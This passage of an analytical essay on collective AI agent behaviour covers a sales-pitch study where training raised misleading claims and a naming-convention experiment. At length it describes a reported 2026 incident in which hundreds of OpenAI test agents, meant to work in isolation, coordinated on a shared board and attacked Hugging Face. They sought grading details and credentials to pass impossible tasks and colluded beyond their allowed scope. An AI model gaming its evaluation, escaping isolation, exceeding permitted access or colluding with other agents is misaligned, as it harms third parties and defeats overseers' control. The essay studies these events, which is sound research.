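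El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. If businesses selected pitches by copying each kind in proportion to the contests it won, the trained kind would grow from 1 per cent of all pitches to more than half in about 39 rounds.

But the misleading claims probably didn't win people over. Training added only about three misleading pitches per 1,000. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 6.2 percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split. The first training method made Qwen's sales pitches more misleading, but they won hardly any more contests. So the extra misrepresentation may be mostly a by-product of learning to write livelier copy, much as Leo's savings are a by-product of hating shops. However, GPT-4o could have missed vaguer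 exaggerations that did help, such as a mention of "high-quality materials".

The models' goals were separate and opposed, since only one of two pitches could win, and no model aimed to deceive. The study supports the selection route, with the audience selecting as a dog breeder does. But it covers only one pass of training, and it cannot show accumulation because every contest has exactly one winner, however good the pitches become.

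### A bias that no member has

Testing models one at a time may not reveal what a group of them will do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired up language models, asked each to choose a name from a list, and rewarded them when their choices matched. Whole populations came to use the same name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual models showed no preference between them.

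A population can come to favour one name even if agents that have never met another choose between the names equally often, because the bias can lie in how agents react to one another. Suppose 100 agents begin evenly split between names A and B. After a mismatch, the agent that said B switches 60 per cent of the time and the one that said A switches 40 per cent of the time. In the first round, about 25 of the 50 pairs will mismatch. Each mismatch adds 0.2 to the expected number of agents using A, which rises from 50 to 55 and keeps rising in later rounds.

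The agents all had the goal of matching one another, but no goal that favoured any particular name. A name is not a resource, so this is not an example of population-level instrumental convergence. However, it suggests that a population could drift towards gathering resources even if each member showed no such tendency when tested alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both organizations study risks from AI.

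OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack.

Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They were looking for some other way to pass, and hoped that Hugging Face held information that would help. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system go through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and record every motive it found:

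- 97 wanted to know more about how the test would be marked.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials that the group could share.
- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

Many agents had no definite idea how the attack would help them. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that it had a large budget left and could help the others even if it found nothing for its own task.

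In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra says the agents did many things for broad, "instrumental convergence-type reasons" and not because they had a specific story about how each step would help them pass. For example, they put a lot of work into getting better internet access, and often described things as general capabilities that might be useful to "the collective". On Bostrom's list, this would come under acquiring resources and improving technology.

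The agents had separate goals that did not conflict, because one agent could pass its task without making another fail. The crowds essay assumes this situation, and the incident partly supports its prediction. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed small teams to work on them, while dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks cooperated on things that would help with any of those tasks. But the different tasks were all exercises in the same test. Agents that were booking flights, writing poems and checking tax returns might have found much less to cooperate on.

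### Assignments, vetoes and mailboxes

The agent that started the board was running short of its budget. When a second agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left, the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly a tenth of all the assignments made on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

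The agents also developed rules for working together. Some agents "owned" a shared resource and decided who could use it, and others could put a plan on hold or veto it. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a stranger, and the first agent dropped it. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

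Some of these practices spread by imitation, as markups did among Alchian's firms. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent set one up about five hours later, apparently without knowing of the first, and other agents used it. A third agent then copied the second, and the practice spread. Each agent that copied the mailbox did so deliberately, but nobody had planned for the whole board to adopt mailboxes.

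The handover suggests that the work did not depend on any particular agent, as in Critch's processes that reach the same result whoever carries them out. The sharp fall in activity on 12 July is harder to interpret, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Activity may have fallen because the coordinators were hard to replace, or just because far fewer agents were left.

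### Agents that risked their own tasks

Each person in the valley had a reason to let the others pay for the proposed road. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free riding on the board. Agents regularly posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail.

Many agents volunteered partly because they believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain one in total. It should volunteer if it cares about another agent's success more than a fiftieth as much as its own.

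Not all of them volunteered readily. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, and others urged it on. It eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. It apparently went through with it after one of the others reminded it of its promise and of how many agents would benefit.

An agent called 49903 proposed one series of these experiments, and several other agents carried them out, but 49903 cancelled its own. Its run was nearly over, and it put the risk to its task at more than 10 per cent and the chance that the result would make any difference at less than 5 per cent. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' altruism had limits, since they would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one.

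More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, although many had recognised that it was outside their task and some had questioned whether it was ethical. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

### Planning or training?

Some of this behaviour may have come from training rather than from reasoning about means and ends. Cotra, relaying OpenAI's report, says the company had trained its agents to collaborate through an approved tool. Agents had also used unapproved message boards during earlier training, which may have helped them earn rewards. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that the self-sacrifice could have a similar origin, if training had rewarded groups of agents for one another's success.

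But Cotra also says that training could not have directly reinforced the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She compares them to people, who have both instincts from evolution and a general ability to plan. On this account, the agents were part Rosa and part Priya. They may have joined the board out of habit and then worked out what to do there.

The closest thing to a removal test came when the coordinator with the large budget sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own project. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as a planner should when a means turns out to be useless. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

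The incident is the best evidence so far for the coalition route, since hundreds of agents pooled their work to gain tools, information and access that would be useful for many different tasks. But it is one event, and the number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because about 95 per cent of them were copies of a single OpenAI research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the decisions of n agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent decisions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 533 agents on the board would provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

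The agents that found the board were also not a typical sample of the tens of thousands in the test. Most agents never found it, and those that did had mainly been looking for a way around an impossible task. Cotra suspects that the impossibility of the tasks mattered more than their subject, because OpenAI has described an agent that also cheated on an impossible task in biology. Checking this would require repeating the test with tasks that could be done, or with unrelated ones. Nobody has been able to do so, because OpenAI shut down the research model after the incident and no longer lets even its own researchers use it.

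Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but say they might have missed it. They worry that its summaries may have made the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. The tally of 100 agents' motives came from this kind of analysis, and they did not have time to check it carefully.
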